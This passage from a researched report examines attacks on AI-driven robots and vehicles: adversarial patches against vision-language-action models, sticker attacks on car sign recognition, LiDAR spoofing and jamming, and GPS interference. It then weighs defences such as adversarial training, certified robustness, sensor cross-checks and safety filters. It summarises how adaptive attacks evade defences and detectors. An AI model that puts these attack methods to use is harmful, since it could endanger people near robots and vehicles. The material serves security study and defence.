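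The counts also depend on where researchers look and what they include. Laflamme and his colleague had to buy their own Go2, so expensive or rare robots probably receive less scrutiny. A manufacturer with no records may have secure robots, or no determined researcher may have examined them. VicOne, the security company that helped build the database, said earlier in 2026 that it had tracked just over 20 public incidents and disclosures involving AI-driven machines in 18 months. The gap between 20 and 1,134 must come largely from different definitions and periods. VicOne also sells security services to robot makers, so it benefits if the subject seems urgent.

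The number of published flaws doesn't measure how often attackers strike. TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security* gives an example from water equipment, where researchers have more records of real attacks than they do for robots. The supplier Advantech had 48 security advisories related to water systems, but none of its flaws appeared in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. Unitronics had only two advisories, but attackers compromised at least 75 of its controllers, often through default or missing passwords. Counts of robot flaws could easily mislead in the same way, because they give equal weight to a record that might describe a laboratory prototype and one that might describe a flaw in thousands of machines.

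### AI models that find flaws

AI is making software flaws easier to find. IOActive (2026), a security company, recalls that in 2017 an attacker still needed specialised knowledge of how robots' software fits together. It argues that attackers no longer need this knowledge, based partly on work with an AI agent that Alias Robotics built for security testing. IOActive sells such testing, but the DJI case supports its point. Azdoufal, a capable software engineer, used Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, to work out how his vacuum communicated with DJI's server.

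More recent results concern software in general. On 2 December 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models found 11 of 21 known past logic bugs without hints. Logic bugs make a program do the wrong thing without crashing, and older automated tools often miss them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the models also found more than a hundred new bugs in one part of the Linux kernel. That matters for robots because many humanoids run on Linux. The results are Anthropic's own account of its models, although maintainers are now patching the Linux bugs.

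Checking the results still takes a lot of work. Finite State, which sells product security services, spent six months using language models to examine the firmware of routers, industrial controllers, car electronics and other devices. Initial screening left 802 suspected flaws that could let an outsider inject commands or code. The team proved that 68 of them, about one in 12, could be exploited. Some of the others may be real flaws that the team couldn't reproduce, so a manufacturer can't safely ignore them.

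An attacker can stop checking after finding one flaw that works, while a manufacturer has to keep going. But the manufacturer has the source code and can run the same search before selling any robots, when repairs don't require updating machines in people's homes. After sale, finding flaws faster helps owners only if repairs keep pace. Half of the robot-specific records lack confirmation of a fix, which suggests that repairs often don't keep pace at present.

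## Do laboratory attacks work on machines in service?

An experiment in which a patch or a laser defeats a robot shows that the attack is possible. The harm it would do among robots in use depends on more than that. Let *a* be the number of attempts per robot per year, *s* the chance that an attempt makes the robot fail, and *h* the average harm from such a failure. The expected harm per robot per year is then

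*a · s · h*

Laboratory experiments mostly measure *s*, under conditions the researchers chose. They provide no information about *a* and little about *h*. Self-driving cars offer the best evidence on whether laboratory results hold in the field, because researchers have attacked their sensors since at least 2015 and have tested some attacks on commercial products.

### The case for doubt

Many of the robot models that researchers have attacked are small or openly available, and commercial robots may run quite different ones. The physical tests mostly used an arm at a fixed table, often with only ten trials per condition. Many attackers had white-box access or could practise on the same model. The table by Li and colleagues lists real-world test data for only one of the six camera attacks that are both black-box and physical. The other five used simulators, images from the web or existing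 driving recordings.

Conditions in a home also keep changing. In their survey of world models, Liu and colleagues stress that an attack's success depends on the robot's pose, the viewpoint, the lighting and the layout of objects, so a trigger can be harmless in one situation and hazardous in another. An experiment covers only a few of the many situations a robot passes through as it crosses a kitchen.

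Most of the experiments also count any failed task as a successful attack, and hardly any tested whether a person would have been hurt.

Finally, someone who wants to hurt a resident or wreck a robot has easier means. They can push the robot over, throw a stone or steal the password to its cloud account. The password may give them control of the robot's movements, which a patch rarely does. On this view, *a* is close to zero for patches and lasers, and a regulator who required tests against them would be guarding against the least likely attacks.

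### The reply

Many of these obstacles to attack are real, but some shrink when many robots share parts. If a manufacturer builds on a public model, an attacker already knows much about the product. In simulation, adversarial patches optimised on one policy also disrupted four others that the attackers had not used to design them.

A low success rate is also less reassuring when attempts cost almost nothing. With *n* independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

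*1 − (1 − s)ⁿ*

If the chance that one attempt succeeds, *s*, is 5%, twenty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. When a printed pattern is placed beside a shop door, each robot that passes counts as a new attempt. But this calculation doesn't hold if the attempts aren't independent. For example, if a product lacks the weakness, showing it the same pattern again will keep failing.

A pattern that works on one robot may work on every robot with the same software, whereas a stone damages only one, and two companies make most humanoids. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues suggest that someone might attack the technology itself to damage the reputation of self-driving services, a purpose that stones serve less well.

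An attack may also take less effort to copy once someone has done the engineering. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) published the design files and parts list for their laser device in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. Attackers who time their pulses to a LiDAR's scan could create about 10 false points in 2017 and 200 in 2020, and this device created more than 6,000. These figures are evidence that attacks are becoming more capable, but not that they are becoming cheaper, and Sato, Suzuki and colleagues describe their more advanced system as costly.

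### Traffic signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial image classifier, a car's sign-recognition system. Later tests on commercial cars also covered only one model each. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested three published attacks on four recent car models from leading brands.

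Each attack used printed stickers to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign from the car's recognition system. The cars' own models are secret, so the team used two publicly available detection models to make two versions of each attack. They drove each car past the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, three times per combination. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign to the driver when it should have.

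The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when attacks built on one model were tried on another. On the commercial cars, only two of 30 combinations (6.67%) worked. Both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, even though its inventors had reported success against a commercial vehicle.

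The 6.67% is an average over attacks and cars, so it understates what a persistent attacker could do. An attacker who tried all six versions would have defeated one car's stop-sign recognition, but none of the other four sign functions tested. Three runs per combination are too few to show that a particular attack never works, since one that works 60% of the time would fail all three runs about one time in 16. But the other 28 combinations of attack and sign function failed in all 84 runs, which is hard to reconcile with a general success rate near 50%.

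Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory partly explains the difference. Three of the four cars remembered a sign they had seen for only one second, even after the team had hidden it for a minute, and forgot it only after driving past its position. Suppose a car has *n* separate chances to recognise a sign, and an attack fools it at each one with probability *f*. If the chances are independent, then

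- an attack that hides a real sign succeeds with probability *fⁿ*, because it must work every time,
- an attack that makes the car see a false sign succeeds with probability *1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*, because it has to work only once.

If an attack has a 50% chance of working each time (*f* = 50%) and gets five chances, it hides a real sign 3% of the time, because it must work all five times. It creates a false sign 97% of the time, because it needs to work only once. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to allow for the system's memory of signs it had already detected, some attacks with published success rates of about 50 to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

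The road tests are weaker evidence for this explanation. The stickers fooled only one car, which did remember signs, and they failed against the only car that did not. They may have failed because the cars' secret models differed too much from the public ones. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales of five brands, although the team tested only one car model from each of four.

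The study still shows why a model's error rate can't be treated as a product's failure rate. The same reasoning suggests that if a home robot remembers where it last saw a person, a brief attack would be less likely to hide that person from it, but a false detection might make it keep avoiding someone who was never there.

### New LiDARs and new attacks on them

Before 2023, research on LiDAR spoofing relied heavily on one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested attacks on nine LiDARs, six of them from a newer generation. The VLP-16 was the only one of the seven LiDARs on which they measured false points where they could form those points into the shape of a car, a person or written text. Another older model fires two lasers at once, so its false points appeared in pairs at the same distance.

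The newer LiDARs either vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, called a fingerprint. Manufacturers added these features to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other, but the features also prevent an attacker from predicting the next pulse. The team could still create false points at random. The number of false points ranged from 28 on one new LiDAR to 19,182 on another, so a robot maker's choice of sensor could make a large difference.

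The same study introduced an attack that needs no prediction and erases objects from a scan with a flood of rapid pulses. Fingerprints blocked most of this attack until Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented an adapted version in 2025. It uses knowledge of the scan to pause the attacking laser between bursts, so the laser can fire much faster without overheating.

| Attack | Older LiDARs | New, with varied timing | New, with fingerprints |
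|---|---|---|---|
| False object of a chosen shape | VLP-16 only | Fails | Fails |
| Removal timed to the scan | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Rapid pulses | Works | Works | At most about 20% of points removed on two models; a third gives little protection |
| Adapted rapid pulses | Not needed | Not needed | 96–100% of points removed on two models |

An attacker must also keep the laser on a moving target. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) gives this as a reason why spoofing from outside is hard to sustain against mobile machines. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues managed it on a straight, flat private road, using an infrared camera and a motor to track a car from 110 metres away. With the car travelling at 60 km/h, the rapid pulses hid a pedestrian from the LiDAR's detection software at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. That is roughly its braking distance, not counting reaction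 time.

The adapted attack worked less well on the road than the table suggests. At 60 km/h it succeeded 100% of the time beyond 40 metres but only 50% of the time between 20 and 30 metres. At the shorter range, the software detected the pedestrian only 49% of the time without any attack, so the attack may have added nothing.

These high-speed tests measured detection, and the software did not drive the car. For a closed-loop test, the team used a small research vehicle with an older LiDAR and the open-source driving software Autoware. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. Under attack, it hit the inflatable car at 5 km/h, and in a separate test at 15 km/h it stopped for a wall that did not exist. These results are strong evidence that false LiDAR readings can cause a collision, but weaker evidence about commercial robotaxis, which the team did not test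 and which may have their own countermeasures.

Newer sensors have defeated some attacks but not all of them. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) cites earlier research showing that existing countermeasures do not reliably prevent a LiDAR from missing pedestrians.

### Satellite navigation in the field

Satellite navigation provides the clearest record of sensor spoofing outside the laboratory. Latvia's air navigation service recorded 26 cases of interference in 2022, 342 in 2023, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026). The service recorded 379 in the first four months of 2026, 5% fewer than a year earlier. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, estimates that aircraft lost GPS 59 times per 1,000 flights in 2025,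 up from 31 in 2022 (The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern*, 2025).

Those figures combine spoofing with jamming, which only blocks the signal. IATA's incident reports count the two separately, and between 2023 and 2025 jamming incidents rose by 67% and spoofing incidents by 193%, according to Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) describes how false signals move an aircraft's position on the cockpit map by miles and set off ground-proximity warnings at a safe altitude.

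Despite this, IATA (2026) counted 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025, down from 1.42 in 2024. Aircraft have other ways to navigate, and pilots can switch off a false alarm. A high *s* with a low *h* is therefore possible in practice, although the margin is limited. Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija* (2026) reports that pilots lost GPS before the Azerbaijan Airlines crash that killed 38 people in December 2024. The interference kept them from landing at their intended airport, but it was not the primary cause of the crash.

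Ships have had similar trouble around the Strait of Hormuz. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* cites an estimate of roughly 1,100 affected ships, some of which appeared at airports or over a nuclear power plant. Each ship broadcasts its position from its own GPS receiver, so when that position is false, other captains see vessels where there are none, as Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* explains. The shipping association BIMCO, in *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026), warns that attackers have also placed false ships near a vessel's course to make it turn or change speed. In August 2026, the Joint Maritime Information Center's *Update 080 to JMIC Advisory Note* still described interference in the Gulf as recurring.

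Many of these aircraft and ships are not the intended targets. According to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference*, Gulf states may be using interference to divert Iranian-designed Shahed drones, accepting the disruption to their own air traffic, shipping and delivery drivers. Spoofing is therefore already a practical weapon against autonomous machines such as drones.

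Printed patches have not become a routine hazard as interference with satellite navigation has, and the difference probably has more to do with reach and motive than with laboratory results. Civilian receivers all use the same faint, publicly documented signals, so an attacker with one transmitter can affect every receiver in a wide area without aiming at any of them or knowing what software they run. A patch has to suit the target's vision model, face its camera and stay in view, and it affects only the machines that pass by. Armed forces also have an urgent reason to interfere with navigation and the money to do it, while nobody has a comparable reason to confuse a household robot.

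Attacks on satellite positioning pose little direct danger to home robots, which make little use of it. They are more relevant as evidence that attackers adopt cheap methods that work on many machines at once. Among attacks on robots, those that exploit flaws in cloud services fit that description better than adversarial patches do.

### What a lack of reports would show

The attacks on traffic signs, LiDARs, touch sensors and VLAs described so far were all researchers' experiments. They leave open whether anyone has maliciously used a patch or a false sensor signal against a household robot, humanoid or robotaxi in service. The hacker who made Ecovacs vacuums shout abuse did attack robots in service, but did not need to deceive a sensor.

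Even if there were no reports at all, the conclusion would depend on how many attacks come to light. Suppose a fleet of 20,000 robots operates for a year without a reported attack, and let *r* be the share of attacks that someone recognises and makes public. If attacks are independent, the highest yearly rate per robot that is compatible with this silence, at 95% confidence, is about

*3 / (20,000 · r)*

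There were probably no more than 6 attacks in the whole fleet if half of all attacks become public, but there could have been 300 if only 1% do.

*r* is probably low for robots. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* notes that the effects of LiDAR jamming end when the interference stops, and an attacker can remove a patch. A robot that drops a cup or bumps into a chair looks clumsy rather than attacked, and its maker may not keep the raw sensor data needed to tell the difference. Counts are uncertain even in aviation, where professionals watch the instruments. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the United Nations' aviation agency recorded 36,253 interference events in the 21 months to September 2024, while a separate working group estimated 41,000 spoofed flights in one month.

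If robots had injured many people in unexplained ways, hospitals, insurers and courts would probably have noticed. A lack of reports would therefore be better evidence against frequent serious injuries than against frequent small failures. It would also describe only the past, when few humanoids worked in homes, and the danger can grow quickly. The number of cases involving aircraft over Latvia, for example, rose from 26 in 2022 to almost 50 times that three years later.

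## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Some defences are meant to keep an attack from changing what a robot does, by hardening its model or checking its sensors. Others limit the harm a robot can do once an attack has succeeded. Most require more computing, slow the robot down or reduce the range of tasks it can perform.

A defence also has to survive adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence. A patch computed for an undefended model may fail on a defended one simply because the model has changed, and the attacker can then compute a new patch. Some defences don't stop even the original patch. Wang and colleagues, whose patches needed only the opening frames of a task, tried compressing or blurring the camera images before OpenVLA processed them. The model failed 81.0% of simulated trials with neither defence, 79.2% with compression and 80.2% with blur.

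### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked examples so that it learns to withstand them. Ideally, a developer would search at every training step for the most harmful attack in *A* and adjust the policy to reduce that harm, which would lower the worst case *W(π, A)* directly. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* instead uses random examples from a wide range of altered images because, it notes, this search takes too much computing for VLAs.

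*Phantom Menace* also used random examples. It trained its four VLAs first on clean recordings, then on a mixture in which 30% of the data contained one of the six simulated camera attacks at a random strength. The table shows OpenVLA's lowest and highest task success rates across the four Libero suites, with each attack at medium strength.

| Attack | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
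| None | 54–88% | 51–85% |
| Laser blinding | 16–68% | 42–84% |
| Projected light | 14–70% | 12–74% |
| Laser colour stripes | 2–45% | 36–85% |
| Electromagnetic colour stripes | 19–63% | 35–76% |
| Electromagnetic truncation | 0–12% | 0–36% |
| Ultrasound blur | 0% | 8–67% |

Success rose most under ultrasound blur in the Object suite, from 0 to 66.6%. Truncation remained a serious problem, and OpenVLA still failed every long task under it. That is understandable, because training cannot restore the part of the scene that truncation removes. It is harder to explain why training helped so little against projected light, which leaves the objects visible.

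The defence lowered performance on clean images by an average of 1.4 percentage points across all four models. The paper's figure of about 3% is close to the average loss for OpenVLA alone, which was 2.9 points. π0 lost the most on long tasks, where its success rate fell from 85.2% to 77.4%.

These results probably overstate the protection. The team tested the trained models only on attack types used in training, and no attacker adapted to the models. The tests also took place in simulation, where the same attacks had done far less damage than on the real arm.

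### New attacks on trained models

Robustness to one attack carries over to some others. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) trained the part of OpenVLA that processes images against one kind of patch. The failure rate fell by an average of 34.2% against that kind of patch, and by 19.1% and 36.0% against patches made with two other methods.

Training against one attack can also give almost no protection against another. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tested the same training method in Libero's Goal suite, where two attacks each reduced an undefended OpenVLA's success rate to 0%. The trained model succeeded in 60.4% of trials under the attack it had trained on, but in only 2.8% under the other, which disrupts the model's attention. A second training method achieved 74.6% and 73.0%, respectively.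 That method comes from the same paper as the attention attack, so its developers knew about the attack.

The team then ran an adaptive test on OpenVLA-OFT. It first attacked both of the robot's cameras with patches optimised on the undefended model, then optimised new patches against each defended model using the same amount of compute. Each figure below comes from 500 simulated trials.

| Suite and defence | No attack | Original patches | New patches |
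|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, none | 97.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Goal, adversarial training | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Goal, borrowed defence | 97.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% |
| Long, none | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Long, adversarial training | 92.6% | 85.2% | 43.8% |
| Long, borrowed defence | 92.4% | 79.4% | 46.6% |

In the Long suite, the adaptive attack roughly halved the success rate of the adversarially trained model. The results for the original patches alone would have suggested that the defence nearly solved the problem. Even the results for the new patches may overstate the model's robustness, since an attacker with more computing power or a better search method might find more damaging patches.

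The "borrowed defence" is meant to avoid repeating adversarial training, which took 50,000 steps for each model. Zhang and colleagues subtracted a model's weights before adversarial training from its weights afterwards, then added the difference to a model trained for other tasks. A difference taken from the Spatial suite alone raised success in the Goal suite from 22.2% to 87.2%. Averaging the differences from two suites did worse (76.6%), because they pointed in almost unrelated directions and their average was about a quarter shorter than either typically was. Scaling the average back up to that length brought success to 95.4%.

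A manufacturer with many specialised models could harden a few and reuse the defence on the rest, if all the models share a design and the same starting weights. In tests on a real robot arm attacked with printed patches, the reused defence raised the average success rate from 20.3% to 45.8%, so more than half of the attacked trials still failed.

### When a model learns to ignore colour

Adversarial training can teach a model to ignore whatever the attacker altered, even if the robot needs that information. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* reports this effect in a defence of SmolVLA against a coloured spotlight. When the spotlight was optimised to do the most damage, the undefended model failed every simulated task, while a model trained on images with randomly changed colours succeeded in 47 to 93% of trials, depending on the suite. Without an attack, the defended model's success rate changed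 by less than 2 percentage points in two suites and fell by 8 percentage points in the third.

The defence reduced performance more than earlier tests had suggested when the team told a real arm which of two balls, one red and one blue, to pick up. The hardened model succeeded in at most 48.8% of trials, compared with 78.8% for the undefended one. An arm that ignored colour and always picked up a ball would be right about half the time. The hardened model also had a success rate of up to 90.5% on images converted to black and white, which is further evidence that it had stopped using colour.

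The team solved the problem by varying brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness in training, but not hue. On the task with two balls, this model succeeded in 95.0% of trials without an attack and 88.8% under attack. A household robot with the cruder defence might have passed an ordinary acceptance test and then handed someone the wrong medicine bottle. Developers who harden a model therefore need to retest it on tasks that depend on the features they altered in training.

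### Training a humanoid against disturbances

Adversarial training can also make a robot more reliable when nobody attacks it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues, in *Keep on Going*, a paper presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, trained walking and dancing policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid alongside a second neural network that tried to make the robot fall. This attacker could slightly change the robot's sensor readings and motor commands. Let *b(t)* be 1 if it interferes at step *t* and 0 if it doesn't, *R(t)* its reward for destabilising the robot, and *λ* the price of each interference. The attacker maximises the average of

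*Σ R(t) − λ · Σ b(t)*

The researchers trained an attacker and the robot's walking policy in turns, so each kept adapting to the other. They penalised the attacker for each interference, so it learned to strike when the robot was most vulnerable, such as when reaching a staircase. An attacker that interfered constantly made the walking policy overcautious.

In simulation, policies trained with random disturbances succeeded in 94.4% of trials under those disturbances but in none under the learned attack. Policies trained with the attacker succeeded in 97.4% of trials under random disturbances and 95.7% under the learned attack. The paper doesn't say whether the 95.7% figure comes from a new attacker trained against the finished policy, which would be a harder test.

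On real ground with no attacker, success rose from 47% to 84% on stairs and from 54% to 90% on slopes. Average success over five kinds of terrain rose from about 65% to 90%. In a two-minute dance, the robot with the ordinary policy lost its balance after 65 seconds, while the other finished. These results are good evidence of better walking, but nobody has shown that the policy keeps a real G1 upright while someone attacks its gyroscope.

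### Certificates

Certified robustness offers a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result. In randomised smoothing, a program adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the model's most frequent answer. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if one answer is sufficiently more likely than the others, no change to the image smaller than a limit called the certified radius can alter it (summarised in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

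Suppose a model has to choose between "stop" and "go". Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, *p* the probability of the more frequent answer, and *Φ⁻¹* the inverse of the normal distribution function. The certified radius *r* is then

*r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)*

With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all colour values, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Turning a single pixel from black to white changes its red, green and blue values by 1 each, so the size is √3, or about 1.73, which is already outside the guarantee. A patch that turned a square of 50 by 50 pixels from black to white would make a change of size 87 or so.

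More noise would enlarge the radius but obscure the image, and a standard deviation of 0.5 is already half the difference between black and white. Smoothing protects against faint changes spread over a whole image much better than it protects against patches.

Randomized smoothing also takes a lot of computing. Even if every noisy copy gives the same answer, the program needs about 300 copies to establish with 95% confidence that *p* is at least 0.99. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual can be enough with little loss. It also extends the method to models that write text, by sorting each answer into a category such as a particular robot command. A VLA's continuous movements are harder to sort this way.

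*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a certificate for patches and continuous movements. The program covers part of the camera image with a mask and runs the model to get a movement. It then keeps that mask in place, adds a second mask at each possible position in turn, and checks whether the movement stays nearly the same. The positions are close enough together that at least one second mask must hide the whole patch. A movement that passes every check is therefore close to one the model would have produced with the patch hidden, whatever the patch looks like. A trial is certified if every movement in it passes.

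The proof holds only for patches up to *M − s + 1* pixels wide, where the masks are *M* pixels wide and start *s* pixels apart. Masks 75 pixels wide that start 38 pixels apart therefore cover patches up to 38 pixels wide. A printed pattern looks twice as wide when the robot is half as far away, so it may exceed the limit as the robot approaches. The proof also doesn't cover a laser or radio interference that disturbs the entire image.

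With 64 masks, one of the settings the team examined, the program must run the model at least 66 times to certify one decision, and more than 4,000 times in the worst case. That could be too slow for a robot that has to react to a moving child.

In simulated patch attacks, OpenVLA-OFT completed 94% of tasks with a certificate for the whole trial, while π0 completed 84% but only 62% with a certificate. A real arm running the related model π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials without an attack, four of ten with a patch, and six of ten with the patch and the defence. Only three of those six successes had a certificate, and the improvement from four to six could easily be chance with so few trials. The team's setting allowed the program to deny a certificate to up to half of unattacked trials.

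Even a full certificate guarantees only that each movement is close to the one the model would have produced with part of the image hidden. If the hidden part contained someone's hand, that movement could still be dangerous.

### Comparing sensors

A robot can detect some attacks by comparing readings from two sensors that should agree. Wang, Xu and Li (2026) noticed in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* that patches which work across many tasks tend to distort where the model perceives the robot's arm. A patch can't change the joint sensors' readings, so their program uses these to calculate where the arm should appear in the camera image, then compares this with where the model's internal numbers place it. If the two positions are too far apart, the program searches for the part of the image responsible and makes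 the model ignore it.

On a real arm running OpenVLA, an adversarial patch lowered success from 19 of 20 trials to 5. The check detected the attack in all 20 trials, and the arm completed 16 of them with the defence active. In simulation, the defence raised OpenVLA's success rate under attack from 0–10% to 40–75%, depending on the attack and the suite, and barely changed it when there was no attack.

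Wang and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on OpenVLA in one suite of tasks. One preserved how the model perceives the arm, and the other used full knowledge of the detector to keep the detection score low. In both cases, patches that avoided detection did little more damage than random noise. This is encouraging, but both attacks were variants of one older method, and a different method might do better.

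The check takes little computing and needs no retraining, but it can miss a patch that changes only how the model perceives the cup. It also relies on the joint sensors, whose readings an intruder with root access could falsify before the program receives them.

Comparing sensors is harder when they measure the surroundings. Suppose a camera places a person 2 metres away and the LiDAR reports nothing within 5 metres. The robot can tell that something is wrong, but not which sensor is mistaken. Averaging the distances would give 3.5 metres, which is dangerously inaccurate if the camera is right. Always using the shorter distance is safer, because an attacker who wants to hide the person must deceive both sensors. If the chance of deceiving each is 10% and the two are independent, the chance of deceiving both is 1%.

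That rule causes more false stops. An attacker who wants to halt the robot needs to create a false obstacle in only one sensor, so the chance of success is 19% on the same figures. A third sensor allows a majority vote, but this helps only if the attacker can't deceive two sensors at once. Bright light may affect a camera and a LiDAR together, and two of the localisation programs that failed under the sliding false wall already combined LiDAR with a motion sensor. Li and colleagues list the fragility of such combinations among the field's overlooked problems.

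How a robot responds to an alarm determines how many false alarms are tolerable. If it checks ten images a second and 0.1% of ordinary images trigger a false alarm, it will have 36 false alarms an hour. That rate is tolerable if the robot briefly slows down each time, but not if it freezes.

Hardened sensors are designed to keep out false signals. Metal shielding weakens radio interference, and padding around a gyroscope absorbs some sound. New LiDARs that mark their own pulses resist older spoofing attacks but not the one adapted to these LiDARs. Such hardware makes an attack more expensive, but a manufacturer can't easily replace it once attackers find a way around it.

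### Safety filters

A safety filter is a separate, simpler controller that blocks or corrects actions that would break a safety limit. It can stop a dangerous movement without identifying the cause, which may be a patch, a backdoor or an ordinary mistake by the model.

Many filters use a control barrier function, which measures how much of a safety margin remains. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person. If *d* is the distance between them in metres, the margin is *h = d − 0.5*. The filter lets the margin shrink only in proportion to its size:

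*rate of change of h ≥ −k · h*

If the person stands still and the robot approaches at speed *v*, the margin changes at the rate *−v*. With *k* equal to 1 per second, the condition becomes

*v ≤ d − 0.5*

The robot may approach at up to 1.5 metres per second when the person is 2 metres away, up to 0.5 at 1 metre, and not at all at half a metre. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the limit falls by the same amount, so at 2 metres the robot may approach at only 0.5 metres per second. The example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, but a real filter has to allow for braking.

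If a false signal adds 3 metres to the measured distance, the filter reads 5 metres when the person is 2 metres away and allows a speed of 4.5 metres per second. When the robot touches the person, the filter still reads 3 metres and allows 2.5 metres per second, because it applies a correct calculation to a wrong distance.

The radio attack on touch sensors exploited this weakness on a real robot. The robot's hand squeezed too hard while the measured force stayed within limits. A filter therefore protects best against a corrupted model when it has its own sensors. To protect best against a break-in, it also needs to run on its own processor.

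Feng and colleagues suggest evaluating such protection by how often a robot satisfies its barrier condition and how quickly its hardware interlocks respond. For the first measure, testers have to measure the true distance with separate equipment, because a filter with false inputs would report a perfect score.

A filter slows the robot's work and interrupts it more often. A robot that must keep half a metre away from people can't hand anyone a cup, so developers need different limits for tasks that involve contact. Choosing between those limits again depends on what the robot senses.

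### Limits on force, speed and mass

Physical limits still protect people when the sensors, model and filter have all failed. If the motor and gears can't move an arm faster than a certain speed, no false image will make it do so. The energy of a moving body with mass *m* and speed *v* is

*E = ½ · m · v²*

A 35-kilogram robot that hits someone at 2.5 metres per second carries about 109 joules. If its drive limits it to 0.5 metres per second, it carries about 4.4 joules. Lowering the speed reduces the energy more than lowering the mass by the same proportion, because energy depends on the square of speed. Feng and colleagues describe the physical layer as the last line of defence and point to ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, which lists limits on force, pressure and energy in contact with the body.

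How well a limit on speed or force protects people depends on how the manufacturer enforces it. An intruder with root access may be able to change a maximum speed stored in ordinary software, but a small motor, a high gear ratio or a clutch that slips above a certain force will still limit the robot. Soft covers also help, because they spread the force over a larger area of the body.

These limits restrict what owners can do with the robot, because an arm too weak to hurt anyone by force alone is also too weak to lift a full pot or support a person getting out of bed. A slow, weak arm can still spill boiling water or push a knife into someone, so limits on force don't make every task safe.

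### Stop circuits and the balancing problem

An independent stop circuit cuts power to the motors without going through the main computer. The trigger might be a button or a bumper that responds to contact. Since the circuit processes no images and accepts no network commands, neither an adversarial patch nor an intruder in the main software can override it. The stop loses that independence if it shares a LiDAR with the navigation program or, like the Vision 60's, accepts commands over a network.

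Cutting the power makes a robot arm with brakes safe, but a humanoid falls when its motors lose power, so it has no equally simple safe state. If the humanoid were a stiff body with its centre of mass 0.7 metres above the ankles, a tilt of 2 degrees would grow to 30 degrees in about 0.9 seconds.

If a stop makes a humanoid robot fall, the fall can be worse than the movement the stop was meant to prevent. When the centre of mass of a 35-kilogram humanoid drops by 0.6 metres, the fall releases about 206 joules. The same robot walking at 1.5 metres per second has about 39 joules of kinetic energy. A limit on walking speed therefore does not limit the energy of a fall.

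A humanoid can respond to an alarm by stepping back, crouching or sitting down before it switches off. This requires working motors and reliable balance sensing for perhaps a few seconds, and the attacker may have corrupted them. One solution is to give the emergency movement its own small processor and motion sensor, with no connection to the network or the main model. This adds cost and weight, and a circuit that keeps a robot balanced is much harder to verify than a switch that cuts the power.

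Feng and colleagues propose testing recovery by deliberately introducing a fault, then measuring how often the fallback routine succeeds and how long it takes. Testing a humanoid this way would mean repeating its emergency movement on stairs, in mid-step and while carrying something, with false sensor readings as well as broken parts. The walking policies trained against an attacker suggest that developers can make failure less likely, but even the better policy failed on real stairs in 16% of trials without an attack. Near children or frail people, a wheeled base that brakes and stays upright is the safer design, though it can't climb stairs.

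## What do robot standards and laws require now?

In most places, a manufacturer can probably still legally sell a robot even if a printed patch can divert its arm or a laser aimed at its LiDAR can keep it from detecting a person. Robot safety standards deal mainly with faults and predictable misuse. The laws that address attackers mostly concern software and networks, and the main European ones do not yet fully apply.

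### How a standard gains legal force

A standard is a document that sets out agreed requirements or test methods. Two international bodies, ISO and the IEC, publish most of the standards that matter for robots. Committees of manufacturers, researchers and officials write each standard, which goes through a committee draft, a wider vote and a final draft before publication.

Publishing a standard does not oblige anyone to follow it, but a law may refer to it, a buyer may write it into a contract, or a court may use it to judge whether a manufacturer was careful enough.

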